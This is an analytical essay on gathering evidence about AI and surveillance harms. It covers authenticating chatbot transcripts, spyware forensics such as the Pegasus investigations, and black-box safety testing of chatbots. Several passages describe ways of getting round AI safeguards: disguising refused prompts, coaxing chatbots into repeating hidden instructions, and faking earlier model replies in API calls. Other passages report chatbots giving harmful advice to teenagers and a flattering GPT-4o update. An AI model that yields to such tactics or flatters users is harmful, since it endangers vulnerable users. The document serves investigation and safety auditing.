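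An export is a plain file that anyone can alter, but it can contain more than the screen shows. ChatGPT's exports, for example, have included timestamps, model names and replies that the user discarded by asking for another answer. Investigators with two exports of the same account should compare the messages themselves, because the files may differ in trivial ways that change the hash.

An API record can include model answers that the caller made up. Many APIs don't store the conversation between requests, so the caller sends all of it each time, including the model's supposed earlier answers. A record in which a model seems to agree to something harmful four times may therefore contain only one answer that the model wrote. Investigators usually produce API records themselves, which makes the contents elicited output, and they should save the complete request, the settings and the exact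 model version.

The best way to check a deployer's log is often to compare it with a routine document from another source. If a benefits agency's log shows that a system flagged a claimant on 3 May, but the letter notifying her is postmarked 1 May, at least one of the dates is wrong. Such comparisons work only for facts that both records contain.

The developer's server log is potentially the fullest record, but users' copies can verify only part of it. An investigator could collect copies of conversations from twenty users who do not know each other and compare them with what the developer later produces. If all twenty match, the developer probably did not rewrite the conversations. But this comparison cannot verify the hidden instructions or internal safety scores, which users never saw and which are often the fields an investigator most wants.

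### Genuine transcripts that mislead

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected AI transcripts that people had posted on X. It describes public share links as highly reliable evidence because they "cannot be doctored or faked". A share link is better evidence than a screenshot because the page comes from the developer's server, where the user can't alter it with an image editor, and because it normally shows much more of the conversation.

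The claim is too strong even about authenticity. A forger can copy the page's design and put it at a similar address. Some services also let users rewrite the model's replies. In October 2024, Character.AI's head of trust and safety told CBS News that a user whose mother was suing the company had rewritten some of a chatbot's replies to make them explicit. The company had an interest in saying so, and an outsider could check the statement only with a log that separated generated words from edited ones.

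Completeness is harder to establish than authenticity. Suppose a woman shares a link to a conversation in which she asks a chatbot whether to keep taking her heart tablets, and it tells her to stop that day and not to mention it to her doctor. The link is genuine, and the model wrote the whole answer.

The transcript may record a piece of fiction that she requested somewhere the transcript doesn't show. She may have told the chatbot a week earlier that she was writing a comedy about a fraudulent doctor and wanted it to stay in character. Many services keep a memory, which is a set of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. She may instead have put the request in her custom instructions, the standing directions a user writes in the settings. Or she may have made it in an earlier message and then edited that message, which on some services removes the original from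 view.

Alternatively, the chatbot may belong to a seller of herbal remedies who has given the model hidden instructions to discourage prescription drugs. The incident then looks like the model's mistake in the transcript, although the company caused it deliberately. Or the transcript may be complete, and the model gave a patient dangerous advice without being led to do so. The visible text is the same in all these cases, so investigators cannot tell from it which finding is right. Any missing context might clear the company or incriminate it.

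Under the Berkeley Protocol, an incomplete item can still be useful evidence, though the gap may reduce its weight, and investigators should capture the surrounding context. This advice works best when the gap is noticeable, as when a trimmed video begins mid-sentence. A transcript that omits the AI system's hidden instructions still looks complete.

Investigators can ask the user to open the memory and custom instructions on camera and to export the entire account. They usually need the deployer to provide any hidden instructions. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions, but a single answer may be made up. If users get the same long passage word for word from many new accounts, it is probably real, because a model is unlikely to generate the same false text every time.

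The second premise therefore holds fairly well for the visible words, if the user cooperates. It is much weaker for the context, because the user can withhold part of it and the deployer controls the rest. An investigator who has not seen the hidden instructions can still report what the chatbot wrote, but should not claim to know why it wrote it.

### How records disappear

Users delete conversations out of shame or fear, or to tidy up, and deleting a conversation often disables its share link. Companies then delete their own copies. OpenAI's usual policy is to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. From May to September 2025, a US court order in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* required the company to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order may also have preserved evidence of harms unrelated to the case.

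When a company retires a model, the transcript remains, but investigators can no longer put the same question to that model.

A company's insolvency can affect all its users' records at once. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company faces government investigations and private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports. Its chat histories were therefore potential evidence, and the bankruptcy also made them an asset to sell.

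*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the records also included network addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when the company selected it, and the company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential.

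The buyer in the Character.ai sale signed a contract on 16 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

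The company then announced different terms for children's data. Chat histories will move to the buyer with the platform, but the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December. The announcement names Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, up from $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities. The court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

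The company did not say in its statement whether anyone would keep the under-18 records. Excluding them protects children from a buyer whose backer is secret. But these records are the most likely to show what the chatbots wrote to children, and a company that has sold its business has little money or reason to keep storing them. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. A court could protect both the children's privacy and the evidence by having a neutral custodian hold the records under seal, for use only in investigations and lawsuits.

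### Consent, third parties and redaction

People tell chatbots about their former partners, patients, colleagues and children. A user can agree to an investigator reading what she wrote about herself, but she cannot consent for the other people she mentions. Under the Berkeley Protocol, analytical reports and similar products should include personally identifiable information only if the people involved have consented and the information serves a direct investigative purpose. Investigators can rarely ask everyone a chat mentions, and contacting a violent ex-partner for permission could endanger the user, so they will usually have to remove such people's details.

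When the user has died or is a child, a relative often gives consent, and the chat may discuss that relative. It is then safer for someone with no stake in the matter, such as an independent lawyer, to read the conversation before the family or the press does.

A public link to a conversation does not mean the user consented to its use. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had selected an option to make them discoverable, many apparently without realising what it meant. OpenAI withdrew the option. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used only posts whose authors seemed to want others to examine an AI system's behaviour. That is a reasonable basis for using a complaint on X, but not a private conversation that turned up in a search engine. They also removed usernames and analysed the posts only with language models that do not retain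 inputs for training.

Redaction should preserve the meaning of a transcript. Consistent labels such as "Person A" let readers follow a conversation that would be unintelligible with blanks, and the report should mark and explain each removal. Drawing a black box over text in a document may leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. Readers can also use exact quotations to find a share link that is still public, so the user should delete the link after the investigator has preserved the page and before the report is published.

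Redacting a file changes its hash. To allow for later redaction, an investigator can combine each message with its own long random number on the first day, hash each combination separately and deposit the list of hashes with a third party. The investigator can later publish, for example, messages 12 to 15 with their random numbers. Any reader can recalculate those four hashes and find them in the list, which also shows how many messages remain private. The random numbers prevent someone from guessing a short private message, such as a name, and confirming the guess by hashing it.

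### Signed and verifiable outputs

Much of this work would be unnecessary if developers signed their models' answers. A digital signature is a code that the developer calculates from the text using a secret key. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The signature could also cover the time, the model version and a hash of the complete input, including the hidden instructions. The user would not see those instructions, but if a court later ordered the deployer to produce them, it could recalculate the hash to check whether they were the ones in use at the time.

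Developers have done more to authenticate AI-generated images than AI-generated text. In 2024, OpenAI began attaching signed information about origin to its generated images under the C2PA industry standard, though taking a screenshot removes it. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models with SynthID, which slightly shifts word choice in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The watermark can show that a passage probably came from Gemini, but not what the user asked, and it is less reliable for short or rewritten passages. At the end of 2025, none of the main consumer chatbots gave users signed transcripts of ordinary conversations.

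TLSNotary, an open-source tool, lets a user prove what a website sent without the developer's cooperation. A third party joins the encrypted connection between the user and the website but cannot read it. The user can conceal private passages when later presenting the proof. This could settle many disputes about authenticity, but the tool is for specialists, the user has to set it up before the conversation, and it cannot reveal hidden instructions.

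Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced an output from a given input, without revealing the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that such a proof took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. That may be acceptable for a single disputed decision, but it is far too slow for everyday chat.

### Preserving one chatbot incident

An investigator without special tools can preserve most of what the user can see in an afternoon:

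1. Check that the user is safe. Ask them not to continue the conversation, delete anything or change any settings, since a new message may alter the stored memory.
2. Record the user's consent, with separate answers for storage, sharing with experts and publication.
3. Film the screen in one take. Reload the page, scroll from the first message to the last, and then open the memory, custom instructions and model details.
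4. Request a full export of the account. Create a public share link only if the user accepts the risk that strangers will find it, and save its address, source code and full page.
5. Hash every file and send the list of hashes to a lawyer or timestamping service the same day.
6. Encrypt the originals, work on copies, and log everyone who handles either.
7. Write to the developer and the deployer asking them to preserve their logs. Give the account name, the conversation's identifier and the times, with the time zone.
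8. List what is still missing, such as hidden instructions or deleted messages, and keep that list with the evidence.

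## Findings drawn from device logs: the investigations of spyware

Investigators of commercial spyware already publish human rights findings that rest mainly on device logs. The best-known program, Pegasus, comes from the Israeli company NSO Group. Once on a phone, it can read private messages, including encrypted ones, and turn on the microphone and camera. In a "zero-click" attack, it infects the phone without the owner tapping on anything, so the victim usually has nothing to report. Much of the published evidence comes from Amnesty International's Security Lab and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab.

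### How a laboratory examines a phone

An examination starts with the owner's consent. The owner can give the laboratory an ordinary iPhone backup, which contains some of the phone's system records. A full copy of the phone's files contains more of them, but investigators may have to break Apple's security restrictions to make one. Amnesty identifies people only if they agree to it, and uses code names for the others.

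Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) explains how the laboratory learned what to look for. On 22 July 2019, Maati Monjib, a Moroccan activist, tried to open Yahoo's French home page. His browser history showed that he was redirected three milliseconds later to an unrelated address full of random letters. The address looked much like the links in text messages that researchers had already connected to NSO.

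An iPhone also keeps a database of the processes, or running programs, that have used the network. Monjib's phone and that of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist, both listed a process named "bh". On 13 September 2019 Radi's browser loaded a page from the same suspicious site. Fifteen seconds later "bh" ran, and 22 seconds after that the phone recorded another unfamiliar process, "msgacntd", which was still active the following evening. Amnesty lists these events twice, in the same order, but the times in its appendix are two hours earlier than in the other version, although both are labelled UTC. Anyone comparing the infection with Radi's diary would need to establish which times are correct.

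Amnesty checked that recent versions of Apple's software contained no legitimate programs with the same names as the suspicious processes. Many of the names look like imitations of Apple's, such as "roleaccountd", which is "xpcroleaccountd" without the first three letters. When a strange process appears just after contact with a known Pegasus server, Amnesty's laboratory treats its name as an indicator of infection and looks for it on other phones. Other names that appear alongside it may also become indicators.

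An early mistake could spread through a list that grows by association, but Amnesty's list has a firm starting point. "bh" also appears in the code of a copy of Pegasus that researchers recovered in 2016, after an attack on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates. The servers provide a separate check. Amnesty identified distinctive features of their configuration, scanned the internet for similar servers, and found 201 Pegasus domains and then about 500 more.

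Pegasus later began deleting its process names from the phone's database but left matching entries in a second table. Amnesty found this mismatch only on phones with other signs of infection. Amnesty also distinguished attempted attacks from infections. On 17 May 2021, a Rwandan activist's phone received at least 20 attachment fragments from an unfamiliar account. Amnesty reported no evidence that this attack succeeded, though attacks on the same phone in June did.

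Amnesty published the domains, process names and email addresses, and the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program that searches a backup for them. Other investigators can therefore run the same search on their own cases.

### Sixty-seven phones and a second laboratory

The report accompanied the Pegasus Project, an investigation by more than 80 journalists that followed a leak of 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, Amnesty examined 67 phones and found that 23 were infected and 14 showed signs of attempted infection. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

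A phone with an inconclusive result may still have been infected. None of the 15 Android phones showed a successful infection, but Android keeps fewer of the necessary logs. Google told reporters that longer-lasting logs would help both investigators and attackers. The success rate (37 of 67, or 55%) does not generalize to the whole list of numbers, because the journalists sought out phones they suspected had been attacked and some owners refused to take part.

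Amnesty and its partners asked Citizen Lab to check Amnesty's forensic methods. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) describes receiving several backups with no information about the owners or the investigation. Citizen Lab confirmed infections in four of them. It also compared Amnesty's 45 process names with a list it had compiled itself, found 28 in common, and reported that it had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app.

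The 28 shared names are good evidence, because two laboratories working separately are unlikely to make the same 28 mistakes. But the laboratories were not entirely independent, because they had exchanged lists of Pegasus domains in July 2020 and both identified process names partly by their timing relative to contact with Pegasus servers. A domain wrongly listed as Pegasus could therefore have misled both.

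### Infection, vendor and government

A spyware investigation can find that someone infected the phone, that a particular company's product did it, and that a particular government ordered it. Traces on the phone may be enough to establish the infection. To name the company, investigators have to match those traces with something outside the phone, such as a recovered copy of the program or a server they have already linked to the company. A phone seldom contains anything that shows which government was the company's customer.

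In a case from July 2026, investigators established that a phone had been infected with spyware and identified the vendor, but not the government responsible. The phone belonged to Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former member of the European Parliament who had served on its committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. In *Espionage Against the European Parliament*, Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues (2026) concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected his iPhone on or around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023. At 10:16 on 21 October, the phone looked up an email address through HomeKit, Apple's software for controlling household devices. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process used mobile data.

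The phone also held records of warnings from Apple about mercenary spyware, which Kouloglou did not recall receiving. The logs dated the attack, and his account of that day showed what the attacker could have learned. He was in hospital for surgery, a journalist who had been targeted with a different spyware product came to visit, and committee members were exchanging messages about their draft report.

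The investigators found no sign that the Greek government was responsible, though it was an obvious suspect because it was already in a scandal over another company's spyware. They also knew of no report that it had ever bought Pegasus. They had seen the same email address in attacks on exiled Russian and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists, and they believe that each address belonged to a single customer. Pegasus also appeared to have been active on the phone in both Greece and Belgium, which suggests a customer with a licence for several EU countries. That inference depends on the laboratory's knowledge of NSO's licences, which readers cannot easily check. Scott-Railton and colleagues named no government and could not say whether the same customer was behind the 2023 infection.

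Investigators can often link victims to one another in this way without identifying the attacker. In 2025, Citizen Lab found that two journalists in Europe had been targeted with Paragon's Graphite spyware, and it found an indicator tying both cases to the same Paragon customer, according to Schneier's *Paragon Spyware Used to Spy on European Journalists*.

Some campaigners infer more from the vendor's identity. Assemblea Nacional Catalana (2026), a group that campaigns for Catalan independence, argues that a Pegasus infection of a political figure creates a strong presumption of state involvement unless someone offers a credible alternative, because NSO says it licenses Pegasus only to states. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on NSO's account of its own sales and does not show which state was involved. In Kouloglou's case, no evidence supported the obvious guess.

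The Catalan case has more evidence to support it. Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (2022) identified at least 63 people targeted or infected with Pegasus and reported "strong circumstantial evidence" of a link to Spanish authorities, but did not conclusively attribute the operation. Spain later acknowledged that its intelligence service had put some Catalan figures under surveillance. Examining the phones could not have replaced that admission.

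### False positives and undisclosed data

The Catalan investigation also drew the most detailed criticism. In *The Pegasus spyware scandal*, Olivas Osuna (2023) argued that nobody had independently validated the results and that Citizen Lab was too secretive and too sure of its method. He said it had wrongly denied that its test could produce false positives, meaning clean phones marked as infected, and objected that it had entrusted fieldwork to a political activist.

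Citizen Lab had given a selection of the cases to Amnesty's laboratory, which validated the method. This answers the claim that there was no outside check, but only for those cases, and sceptics may want a reviewer that is not a regular partner. In December 2022 Citizen Lab corrected a labelling error in one case, rechecked all 65 forensically confirmed cases and found one more mistake, a date with the day and month reversed. It said the labelling error was not a false positive, because the test had correctly detected an infected device. That is right, but a labelling error can still attach a correct result to the wrong person.

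The test's rate of false alarms is harder to estimate without a control group, in this case a large set of phones that nobody had reason to attack. Amnesty compared infected phones with clean ones but did not say how many clean ones it had examined. Even if a test of 300 clean phones produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1%, and a laboratory screening 1,000 uninfected phones would then wrongly flag about ten. A false alarm is much less likely when several traces occur in the right order within a minute, as on Radi's phone, than when the only evidence is one familiar name.

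Syynimaa, who examined the criticisms of the two laboratories, defends them by arguing that indicators should catch as many infected phones as possible, even if they raise some false alarms, because an analyst then investigates each match. A match from the Mobile Verification Toolkit is therefore a reason to investigate and not yet a finding. Readers also have to trust the analyst's judgement, unless the analyst publishes the reasons for it.

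Syynimaa also discusses the objection that the laboratories disclose so little that people could forge the indicators. But disclosure also creates a risk, because a forger could copy published process names into a backup. When Citizen Lab first reported on the exiled journalists in 2024, it redacted the email address that appeared on Kouloglou's phone. Very few people could therefore have known to plant it there, so its presence is stronger evidence than a published indicator would have been. Keeping some indicators private makes sense, provided that a second laboratory can see them.

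Privacy is another reason to withhold data. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) places an infection between December 2025 and January 2026, but omits the exact date and time to protect the activist, who asked to remain unnamed. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the infection with events in the activist's life, although they can do this for Kouloglou.

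### Spyware evidence in court

On 21 November 2024, the Civil Court in Bangkok dismissed a lawsuit against NSO by Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, a pro-democracy activist. Researchers had found that Pegasus infected his phone three times in June and July 2021. According to iLaw's *Thai Court Dismisses Spyware Case Against NSO Group, Citing Insufficient Evidence*, Citizen Lab's memo stated that Pegasus had attacked him but did not clearly explain the analysis or give details of the indicators from his phone. The court objected to this missing reasoning, which a fuller expert report might have supplied, but did not find the forensic method unreliable.

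Meta, which owns WhatsApp, did better against NSO in the United States, where it won $168 million in 2025, the Associated Press reported. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but left NSO liable. Meta had logs from the servers that NSO had used to reach its targets, and the court could order NSO to produce documents, while Jatupat had his phone and the laboratory's memo.

### The police app from Xinjiang

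In another investigation, the main evidence was the software itself. Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use a mobile app to connect to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that collects data about residents and flags people it rates as potentially threatening. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy* reports that the group then spent 14 months reverse engineering the app (working out how it operates without the developer's plans) with Cure53, a German security firm.

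Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) used the code of a police app to describe what officers had to enter and whom the authorities wanted them to investigate. The code listed 36 types of people for data collection, including those who had stopped using smartphones and those who did not socialise with their neighbours. Residents could have described the questions police asked them, but probably not the categories behind those questions.

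HRW had the officers' app but not the central platform, so it could not read the rules the platform used to flag people. The app's code also could not show what happened to any particular resident. HRW had reported on the platform in February 2018 and knew from other evidence that the authorities had detained some of the people the platform targeted and sent them to political education camps.

### How far the method carries over to AI

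Spyware leaves evidence on the victim's own device. Kouloglou could hand his phone's records to Citizen Lab without asking NSO or any government. A benefit claimant has no device that holds such evidence, and a chatbot user can see the conversation but seldom has the server log. The chatbot's model runs elsewhere, as the Xinjiang platform did, so taking apart its mobile app would reveal little.

Investigators can examine the software itself when a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They cannot read it as HRW read the police app, whose code contained its categories in words, because a model's weights are only numbers. They mostly have to learn what the model does by testing it.

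Those tests produce less stable evidence than a phone does. A process name in a saved backup stays the same each time an investigator checks it, and the same name can appear on phones in Morocco, France and Hungary. A language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, an investigator who asks 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.99^50). Failing to reproduce a user's transcript is therefore weak evidence that the user invented it.

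Finding Pegasus on the phone of a politician who is investigating Pegasus nearly proves abuse, because there is hardly any innocent explanation for it. But proof that an agency ran a scoring system, or that someone used a chatbot, establishes only that a lawful product was in use. The investigator still has to show that a particular output was wrong and that it caused harm.

A second laboratory can re-examine a phone years later. Kouloglou's first infection was more than three years old when he contacted Citizen Lab. A laboratory can also re-examine a saved chatbot transcript, but if the model has been retired, it may be unable to measure how often the model would have given the same answer. An investigator who suspects a chatbot of causing harm should therefore invite a second laboratory to test it while the model is still running, rather than wait until the first analysis is finished, as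 Amnesty could with its phone backups.

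## Tests of model behaviour: what they can and cannot show

An investigator can find out what a public chatbot will write by opening an account and asking it. This is a black-box audit, a test that uses only a system's inputs and outputs or its results. It gives the most direct support for the premise that outsiders can observe a system's behaviour without seeing its code or model. But it yields only elicited output, which the system produced because an investigator asked for it, and people often cite such output as proof of something else.

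### Four claims about a harmful output

If a chatbot gives a dangerous diet plan to a test account posing as a 13-year-old, the investigator might want to make any of four claims.

| Claim | What it states | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can produce this output | One genuine output, with the complete conversation |
| Tendency | The system produces it at some rate under stated conditions | Many trials, a rule for choosing the prompts, and a count of every result |
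| Occurrence | The system has produced it for real users | Users' transcripts, public posts or the company's logs |
| Harm | Someone came to harm because of it | Evidence about a particular person and what they did after reading it |

A test can show in an afternoon that an AI system is capable of giving harmful answers, but not that any user has received one. It can still make this likely. If a chatbot answers four in ten plain questions harmfully, and thousands of teenagers ask such questions every week, some of them have almost certainly received a harmful answer. A real user's transcript proves that the system can give a harmful answer and has done so, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

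Campaigners tend to conflate these claims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would help plan violent attacks, and found that eight in ten regularly would. CCDH's summary then discusses a fatal school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had earlier banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without alerting the police. This is serious, but CCDH does not state that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting, and a reader who sees the two together may assume that it did. Counting a test result as an incident causes similar confusion.

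### Repeated and paired prompts

The simplest way to measure a tendency is to send the same prompts many times. In *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to an OpenAI model 20 times each through its API, which makes repetition easy. Researchers coded 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. They also held long conversations through ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Few civil-society tests get as much outside checking as these conversations did. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them.

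The 1,200 responses came from 60 prompts, each answered 20 times, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,200. Twenty answers to one prompt show how consistently the model handles that prompt, but they reveal little about how it would handle a different one. If the model had always given the same kind of answer to a given prompt, one response per prompt would have been as informative as 20.

In a paired test, the investigator sends two prompts that differ in one attribute and compares the answers. American civil rights groups have long done this in person, by sending a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes to ask about the same flat. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked language models for advice about people whose names suggested a particular race and gender. One model recommended offering $79,375 to a lawyer with a name like Tamika and $82,485 to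 a lawyer with a name like Todd. Since nothing else in the prompt changed, the name must account for any difference that persists over many repetitions, though a name can suggest social class as well as race. The test does not show that any employer paid a woman named Tamika less.

### Amnesty's test accounts on TikTok

Some systems respond to who the user seems to be, so investigators create accounts that imitate a type of user. For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), a study of TikTok's algorithmic "For You" feed, Amnesty International and two partner organisations ran automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. Some accounts rewatched videos about mental health to signal an interest in it. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos in their feeds were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the share for accounts that showed no such interest.

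The comparison accounts make this a much better study because, without them, nobody could tell whether the algorithm was reacting to what an account watched or showing everyone the same videos.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the EU's Digital Services Act, citing features including infinite scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission could demand internal documents that Amnesty never had, so its finding gives independent support to Amnesty's concern about the design. It does not confirm the figure of nearly half, which describes simulated viewers who stuck to one subject more closely than most teenagers would.

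### A random sample of Grok's images

Investigators don't need simulated users when a system publishes its outputs. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to have its chatbot, Grok, edit pictures other people had posted, and Grok posted the results publicly. For *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images of Women and Children* (2026), CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January.

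CCDH counted a realistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. About 65% of the 20,000 images in the sample met this definition, which scales up to about 3 million images. About 100 images in the sample were sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

Sampling error is a small problem here compared with the coding rule. If the researchers coded every image correctly, the 95% range for the images of children runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. *The New York Times* counted only sexualised images of women and put them at 41% of 4.4 million images over nine days, an estimate it described as conservative. CCDH's rule would include an ordinary beach photograph, and an apparent age is always partly a guess. CCDH also did not examine the original pictures or the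 users' requests, so it could not determine how many people Grok had undressed without their consent.

Even so, the study shows that these images were produced in actual use, on a scale that no set of test prompts could establish, because real users had asked for them. Virginia and Oregon have since sued over Grok's sexualised images of children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The method does not work for most chatbots because their conversations are private.

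### Two tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

CCDH tested ChatGPT again in late 2026 for its report *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers used four accounts, based in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, with birth dates that made the users 13 (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan for an Account*, 2026). They asked about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. They coded an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behaviour, or presented the behaviour as positive or normal. Answers with enabling information counted as harmful even if they also included warnings or crisis lines.

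Of the 120 plain prompts, 41% drew a harmful answer. The researchers then disguised and resubmitted the requests that had drawn harmless answers, and the share of harmful answers across the tests rose to 82%.

The 82% is a running total for the two rounds, and it depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed themselves. If both percentages refer to the same 120 prompts, the safeguards failed on about 49 when the researchers asked plainly. Disguising the requests worked for about 49 of the remaining 71, or 69%, which brought the total to about 98. For a curious child who simply asks, 41% is the relevant number. The disguised requests measure how well the safeguards hold up against someone trying to get round them.

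The coding rule is strict, which is defensible when the user is 13. But it puts a detailed plan in the same category as a fact mentioned in passing with warnings. Separate counts would let readers apply their own standard.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on a larger test. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI introduced a set of protections, also called ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026 and half afterwards. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 distinct mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline, so the testers could not adjust the standard to suit the answers. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists thought necessary.

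The institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. In separate testing that lasted weeks, two accounts produced four alerts in total. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious the conversation is.

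After reading a draft, OpenAI told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to a help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The institute stood by its interpretation. The results from the accounts linked for longer do suggest that the alerts are unreliable, but the institute overstates the evidence that account history explains the results. The new accounts were on the free plan and the accounts that produced alerts were on a paid plan, so history was not the only difference between them.

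The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) suggests a failure rate that the test did not measure. The experts thought that only 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, and OpenAI had never promised one alert per prompt. CCDH's parent accounts received three alerts, two in Ireland and one in the UK, but with only one account per country, that difference may mean nothing.

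### Why a repeated test gives different results

A language model's answers to the same question vary because it usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random from a list weighted by likelihood.

Chance also affects comparisons between models. In *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, Quinn reports on another CCDH study, which sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o. CCDH coded 63 of GPT-5's answers as harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's, and concluded that the newer model was worse. If the two sets of answers were independent samples from equally safe models, a gap that large would occur about one time in six. Because both models received the same prompts, a better analysis would count the prompts on which only one model failed.

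Companies also change models without changing the name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Two investigators who tested "GPT-4o" a week apart that month could have tested different models. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison has a similar problem, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September as well as adding the teenage settings.

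Personalisation also makes answers vary. A chatbot with a memory may answer a new account and a year-old account differently, and the user's stated age, country and subscription may matter too. For this reason, CCDH and the institute both used accounts with known settings.

An app and an API can also behave differently even when they use the same model, because the app may add hidden instructions, filters and stored memories. ChatGPT for Teens consists largely of such additions, so a test through the API would miss most of what OpenAI had promised parents. OpenAI raised this difference in objecting to the GPT-5 study, which had used the API. The objection is valid for claims about ChatGPT, but not for claims about the model, which other companies build into their own products without ChatGPT's filters.

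### No harmful output in 300 trials

Suppose an investigator sends a chatbot 300 prompts of one kind and gets no harmful answer. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *p*)^300

The highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. That value is just under 1%. Statisticians approximate it with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, so 300 clean trials leave a rate of up to about 1% possible and 3,000 leave up to about 0.1%.

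A rate of harmful answers far below 1% can still matter. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and people have ten million such conversations with the chatbot every day, it will produce about 1,000 harmful answers a day. An investigator running 300 trials would have a 97% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The ten million is the exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which a harm could have occurred. Outsiders seldom know this number. It should include only conversations like those tested, so a failure rate for questions about self-harm shouldn't be multiplied by a total that includes requests for recipes and computer code.

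Developers can run far more trials than a charity can, and they can also search real conversations. A small outside test is therefore good at finding common faults but cannot show that a system is safe. A company that cites a test that found no faults as reassurance reads too much into it.

### The complaint that tests are contrived

Companies often reply that the testers manufactured the result. When *The New York Times* showed a court that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI answered in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts. After Amnesty repeated its TikTok research with accounts in France in 2025, TikTok said that the experiment ignored how real people use the app and was designed to reach a predetermined result.

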